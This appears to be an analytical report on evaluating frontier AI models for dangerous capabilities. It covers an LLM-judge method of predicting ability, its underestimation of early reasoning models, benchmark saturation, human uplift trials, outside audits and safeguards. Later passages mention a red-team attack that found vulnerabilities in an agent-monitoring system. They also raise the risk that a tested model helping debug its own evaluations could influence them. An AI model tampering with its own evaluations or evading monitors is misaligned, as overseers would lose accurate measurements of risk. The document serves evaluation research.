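The researchers sorted models into half-year groups of about eight and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. They treated a task as easy if the three strongest models in the earlier group had all solved it. For each new model, they kept only its correct solutions to at most 100 easy tasks. They used these solutions to try to predict the model's ability on the remaining tasks, which they measured separately with an item response model.

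The most accurate method used a language model as a judge. The judge saw a task with two correct solutions and had to say which came from the more capable model. The researchers showed it each pair twice, with the order reversed, in case it favoured whichever came first. They already knew the abilities of the earlier models, so they compared those models' solutions with one another to learn how large a difference in ability a given preference implied. They then placed a new model on the scale by comparing its solutions with those of the earlier models.

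The table shows the average squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, across science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the average ability of the earlier group | 1.37 |
| Simple features such as length and style | 0.86 |
| Numerical summaries of the text (embeddings) | 1.01 |
| Judge scores one solution at a time | 1.01 |
| Judge compares two solutions | 0.26 |

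Comparing pairs cut the squared error 5.3-fold, so the typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between subjects, the squared error fell only 2.4-fold, with a range from 1.1 to 5.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. A forecaster could instead assume that abilities would rise by as much in early 2026 as they had in the previous half-year. By a rough calculation from the study's ability estimates, this forecast would have had a squared error of about 0.14 in coding and 0.13 in cybersecurity, compared with the judge's 0.11 and 0.20 for the same period. So in the two subjects where the judge did best, extending the trend would have done about as well. In mathematics, where progress slowed, it would have done worse than the baseline.

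Unlike a trend, the judge can tell apart two models released at the same time. It gets much of its information from the model's written reasoning, which many companies don't show. Hiding this reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. But in a coding test with all reasoning hidden, the judge still beat the baseline for each of six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

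### The models that break the pattern

The method was less reliable in earlier periods. The researchers could go back to early 2024 for mathematics and science, and in four of the ten periods the judge did no better than the baseline.

The judge failed worst on the first reasoning models, in early 2025. In mathematics, its squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. It placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. When its estimate implied a 50% chance of success on a typical task (one with a slope of 1), the real chance was between 89% and 95%. Removing the unfamiliar reasoning text only lowered the error to 3.37, so the text was only part of the problem.

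One bad half-year among several good ones may be acceptable for ranking ordinary models, but it is much more serious for an upper bound. Evaluators need the bound mainly for a model that has suddenly become much more capable, and the method failed on that kind of model. Its estimate was also too low, which can lead a company to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards, whereas an estimate that is too high leads to unnecessary ones.

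The usual error bars would not have given a warning. The researchers calculated them by leaving out one earlier model at a time and predicting it from the others. This measures how well the method works on familiar kinds of models, and no earlier group contained a reasoning model.

Reading more solutions doesn't always help either. In mathematics in early 2026, the error grew as the judge compared more tasks and didn't come down again. If a judge has a consistent bias, more comparisons only increase confidence in the wrong answer. In one of the study's examples, the judge rated a solution higher because it included an explicit derivation, whether or not it was correct. A strong model that leaves out its working could therefore look weak.

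The method can still give evaluators a good reason to look for harder tests if the judge finds that a new model solves easy tasks in a surprisingly capable way. If the judge finds nothing unusual, evaluators should not take that as proof of a limit.

### What harder or different evidence would cost

The obvious response to saturation is to write longer tasks. Suppose METR added 50 tasks of 32 hours each and timed two people completing every one. That would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time, and by one estimate the timings alone would cost well over a million dollars. Failed attempts and task design would add to the cost.

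A large company can afford a million dollars, so the delay is the bigger obstacle. A time horizon that starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 131 days reaches 32 hours about six months later. Models might solve half of the tasks before people had finished timing them. Something like this seems to have happened with MirrorCode, a set of very long programming tasks that METR made with Epoch AI. Models had partly saturated it while it was still in development.

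Unsolved research problems avoid some of these drawbacks. Nobody has to write an answer key in advance, the model can't have memorised the solution, and some problems are hard enough to test much stronger models. Evaluators can give the same new problems to several models at once to compare them. But each problem works only once, because its solution may end up in the training data of later models.

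A model's failure to solve open problems rules out very little, because most dangers don't require solving one. Entry-level researchers rarely solve one, so a model could replace them and still fail every open problem it is tested on. Open problems are good for showing that a model can do something new.

Trials with people measure the danger more directly, because they test how much a model helps someone attempting a difficult task. In an Anthropic trial, experts used Opus 4.6 to write step-by-step protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols contained an average of 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. The threshold for concern was fewer than 1.8, so the model clearly failed this test while it was passing most others.

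Even so, the result is hard to compare with earlier ones. Participants who used the older Opus 4.5 made fewer critical failures, 5.6 on average, but they had four days instead of three. Anthropic had also relaxed the test by lowering the threshold for concern from an average of 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, which it decided better reflected the obstacles in real laboratory work. The Opus 4.6 average would have been above either threshold, but changing the threshold between models makes the argument less convincing.

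Small trials can miss important differences. In another of Anthropic's trials, 20 biologists wrote reports on new biological workflows, some with a model and some with only the internet. Those with a model scored about twice as high, and there was no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But a trial with about ten people per group reliably detects only differences larger than the usual spread between participants. Anthropic also supported a larger trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

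Expert surveys are quick, and some of their faults are easy to fix. METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option such as "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 1%. Making the answers accurate is harder, because respondents have to imagine what a model could do with the best possible harness, which doesn't exist, often after using the model for only a few weeks.

Outside audits can correct a developer's reasoning, as METR's did, and uncover practical problems. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But METR only began its official review of the February Risk Report on 6 March 2026 and delivered its findings on 27 April, more than eleven weeks after the release of Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the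 review didn't cover.

Auditors also depend on the company for much of their evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires a full outside review only when a report both covers models past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information.

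Developers now use the model being tested to help with the testing, so auditors also need to check whether it influenced the results. Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the tests it was being evaluated with and to analyse the results. Anthropic found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had coherent, dangerous goals, but acknowledged that a model with such goals could influence the tests meant to measure it.

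### Will any existing benchmark still rule out danger in 2027?

In spring 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity predicted that, if progress continued at its current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in leading models. Much of what has happened since supports this. METR's time horizon tasks reached their limit in May, and by November models had solved every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier and scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter.

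However, the prediction covers every benchmark and every danger, and ruling out a danger takes only one essential step that models can't do. In February, Anthropic reported a test in which models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and get past the screening that gene synthesis companies use. Models managed one or the other, but none could reliably do both. METR's November tasks also include some that require judgement, and on those the best models were only near the bar. Either kind of test might still be useful after mid-2027.

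Tests of reliability might also still show limits after tests of ability no longer do, even on benchmarks that models saturate when given many attempts. A plan with 100 steps, each of which has to work the first time, succeeds only 37% of the time even if every step is 99% reliable. Such limits don't rule out dangers where an attacker can try again, as in many cyberattacks.

The prediction seems likely to be right for software and AI research, where tests have saturated fastest, but is less certain for biology. Developers would be safest planning as though it were right in every field, because models can saturate a new test in less time than it took to build.

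If a model has a dangerous ability, a good test won't rule it out, and more testing won't make it safe to treat the model as harmless. The developer then has to rely on safeguards. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to introduce stronger safeguards whenever it couldn't make the case that a model was below a threshold. This worked for the protections it activated in May 2025, which proved affordable.

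For higher levels, Anthropic cites a RAND report according to which security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has committed only to measures it expects to manage alone, and it recommends the stronger ones for the whole industry.
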